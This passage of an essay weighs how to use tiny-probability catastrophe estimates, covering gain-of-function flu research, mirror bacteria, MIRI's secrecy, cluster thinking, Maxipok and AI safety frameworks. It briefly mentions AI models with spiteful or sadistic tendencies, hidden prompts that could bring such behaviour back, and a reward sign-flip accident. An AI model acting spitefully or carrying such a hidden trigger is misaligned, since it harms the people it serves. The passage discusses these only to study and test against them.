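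Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch research, used the same kind of multiplication in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He argued that figures from ordinary laboratories didn't apply to his, which had extra barriers and vaccinated staff. After allowing for such precautions, he expected a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe. His estimate of the annual risk is at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure.

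Fouchier is right that a laboratory's own precautions matter more than an industry average. But as with Mangano's tiny figure for a black-hole disaster, the chance of a mistake in the argument matters far more than the estimate itself. If there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier's adjustments are wrong and the critics' lowest estimate is right, the risk is about one in ten million a year, some 3,000 times his estimate. The mildest of the critics' pandemics kills about 20 million people, so this risk amounts to two expected deaths a year. With the critics' highest figures, it is about 1,400. Research that leads to a good vaccine could easily be worth two expected deaths a year, but 1,400 would be much harder to justify.

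The American government paused funding for some of this research from 2014 to 2017, then replaced the pause with a review of individual projects. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends a similar review to organisations that fund biology. Funders would compare risks with benefits, but researchers who study biological agents that could cause widespread harm would also have to show, among other things, that they can work safely and that the public is likely to gain substantial health benefits soon. These conditions protect against convenient estimates, because researchers can't meet them just by changing a probability.

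Scientists reached agreement more easily about mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known organisms use the same forms. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite ones. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create them without strong evidence that they would be safe. One of the scientists, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

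The warning didn't depend on a probability. Mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and chemists could still make individual mirror molecules for medicines, so scientists gave up little by stopping. They could also resume the work if the danger turned out to be smaller than they feared, but nobody could remove a bacterium that had spread through the soil. Deciding where to stop was harder. At meetings in 2025, scientists discussed whether making a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would bring them too close to creating mirror life. A ribosome on its own can't infect anyone, so the case against making one depends on what other people might do with it later.

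MIRI's decision to withhold research is harder to judge. In 2018, Soares announced that most of its new results would stay private unless someone specifically decided to release them. He worried that some results could speed up dangerous AI, and also wanted researchers to explore ideas without first asking whether publication would be safe. In December 2020, MIRI reported that the main research begun under this approach had largely failed, and that it would look for other strategies. By 2024, it prioritized informing the public and policymakers about the dangers of AI over technical research.

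The failure doesn't show whether secrecy was a mistake. If the ideas didn't work, publishing them might have done no harm, and outside critics might have found the problems sooner. Taylor's account suggests that secrecy also harmed the researchers. The scientists who gave up trying to create mirror bacteria could explain the danger to everyone and still refuse to make them. MIRI thought the explanation might be dangerous, so outsiders couldn't tell how much harm its secrecy had prevented.

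### One consideration among several

In a 2014 essay for GiveWell, Karnofsky distinguishes two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds one chain of assumptions and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, she considers what each of several perspectives implies she should do, and limits the weight of any perspective that might be badly wrong.

Suppose the research group compares projects A and B from three perspectives. On expected value, A is better by a hundred to one. B is better on the other two, because it will almost certainly help someone and because the group could notice and correct its mistakes. If the group gives each perspective equal weight, it will choose B by two to one. It would still choose B if the catastrophe had a trillion times as many victims, because a larger number of victims doesn't increase the weight given to expected value.

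Cluster thinking protects the group from a single absurd figure, but the result depends on which perspectives the group includes. Someone could add "Which project are fewer people working on?" and "Which would future generations prefer?" and change the result to three to two for A. The method is most useful when people choose the perspectives before they know which option each will favour. Even then, if A's estimate is right, the group has rejected a project with a hundred times the expected good of B because A's benefits were hard to check.

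*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which the philosopher William MacAskill co-wrote, makes a different case against a single overriding aim. It criticises Bostrom's Maxipok rule, under which anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In its main example, terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with advanced bioweapons this century. A strong world government would remove the danger but make the whole future 5% less valuable, because it would lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity.

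For any action x, let Px be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and Kx the average value of the future if we do. Pb and Kb are the same quantities if we do nothing special. Then

change in expected value = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

If an ordinary good future is worth 1, the world government's effect on survival is worth (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01. Its effect on the quality of the future is worth 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the government does more harm than good, although Maxipok recommends it.

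Maxipok would be a good rule if almost every possible future were either superb or nearly worthless, because then only the chance of a superb one would matter. MacAskill and his co-author find that unlikely. A permanent dictator, for instance, could create a society anywhere between the best and the worst. They also think people alive now may make lasting decisions about issues such as the legal rights of digital minds and who owns resources in space. Their proposals include temporarily banning space settlement and requiring governments to renew major treaties at intervals, so that early mistakes don't become permanent.

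The formula treats catastrophe as a fixed zero point, so it leaves out actions that change how likely the worst futures are relative to ordinary extinction. Suppose the world government also adds a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent tyranny that tortures its subjects. If that future is 1,000 times as bad as a good future is good, the extra loss is 0.001, which is small compared with the other terms. If it is a billion times as bad, the extra loss is 1,000, which outweighs all the other terms. The s-risk can therefore determine the result of an expected value calculation even when a person carefully includes several considerations. Expected value doesn't limit the weight of any one consideration, so to keep the s-risk as one among several, she needs a method that does, such as cluster thinking.

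AI developers' safety frameworks mostly avoid calculating expected harm by using capability thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, is meant to prevent harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defines levels of ability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and requires specified safeguards for models that reach them. Staff can test whether a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon, which is much easier than estimating how many people will try to make one and how many victims there will be.

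The thresholds work less well for s-risks. Like the severity scale in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, they don't distinguish an s-risk from a far smaller disaster. They also measure a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. A model with the sadistic character that CLR worries about would cross a threshold only if it was also capable enough, even though it could lead to a very different future from a harmless model with the same abilities.

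### How much each use demands of the estimate

The four uses generally depend less on the estimate of project A as we move from making prevention of the catastrophe the goal to treating the catastrophe as one consideration among several. The exception is withholding work, which can require almost no numbers, as with mirror bacteria, or a great many, as with bird flu.

| Use | What the group has to know | When it is most likely to fail |
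|---|---|---|
| Goal | How much the work changes the risk, in which direction, and how that compares with other projects | The work has no effect or makes the outcome more likely |
| Design constraint | Which design is closer to the outcome | The safer design is much less useful |
| Withholding or stopping | Whether the harm is plausible and irreversible, and what stopping would cost | The benefits are large, or other people do the work anyway |
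| One consideration | Whether the outcome favours an option, and roughly how much weight it deserves | The limit on its weight is too low for a danger that is real |

A group could work mainly on ordinary alignment problems while also rejecting any design that one sign error could turn into a torturer and asking outsiders to review results that seem dangerous to publish. It has a reason to make reducing s-risks a goal as well only if it thinks the estimate is good enough to compare with project B. Even then, it is safer for a few small organisations to do this than for the whole field, because they can explore the danger without making everyone else's plans depend on the same guesses.

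### What record would show which use works

We would learn almost nothing by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. If 30 years pass without one, the annual risk could still be nearly 10%, because at that level there would be about a 5% chance of getting through 30 years without a catastrophe. We could not realistically wait long enough to distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a trillion. To build a useful record, we would have to write down predictions about smaller, more frequent events before they happen.

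For CLR, those events could be changes in AI systems. Its researchers could predict how much a training method will reduce spiteful behaviour in the next generation of models, then have an independent team test them. The team should also look for harmful side effects, such as hidden prompts that bring the behaviour back. If the improvements regularly disappeared in stronger models, that would be a good reason to expect the method to have little effect on AIs decades from now.

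Researchers could test the design constraint by deliberately repeating the GPT-2 accident in a safe setting. They could train 50 small models on detailed ratings that distinguish bad text from the very worst, and 50 on ratings that give all bad text the same label. They would then flip the sign of the reward and ask people who don't know which model is which to judge the text. If Yudkowsky is right, the models trained on detailed ratings should produce the worst text far more often. If both groups produce it equally often, the models have probably learned the difference from ordinary writing, and a shared label offers little protection.

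Groups that withhold research could keep a sealed list of their results, with a sentence on the harm they fear from each. Five years later, outside reviewers could check which results other people had published and whether the harm had followed. If 45 of 50 had appeared elsewhere and done no damage, the group was too cautious. If several had helped someone build something dangerous, secrecy had at least delayed the harm. MIRI could start with the research it abandoned in 2020, since showing a failed approach to one trusted reviewer carries little risk.

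Researchers can compare expected value with cluster thinking and thresholds only on decisions whose results are already known. They could collect several hundred past decisions about engineering and medical safety, remove the names and outcomes, and have separate panels decide every case, with each panel using a different method. They could then count the disasters each panel would have prevented and the useful projects it would have blocked. If a method did badly even on these familiar risks, there would be little reason to trust it with remote ones. A method that did well might still fail on project A, because most of the cases would involve risks closer to one in 100 than one in a billion.
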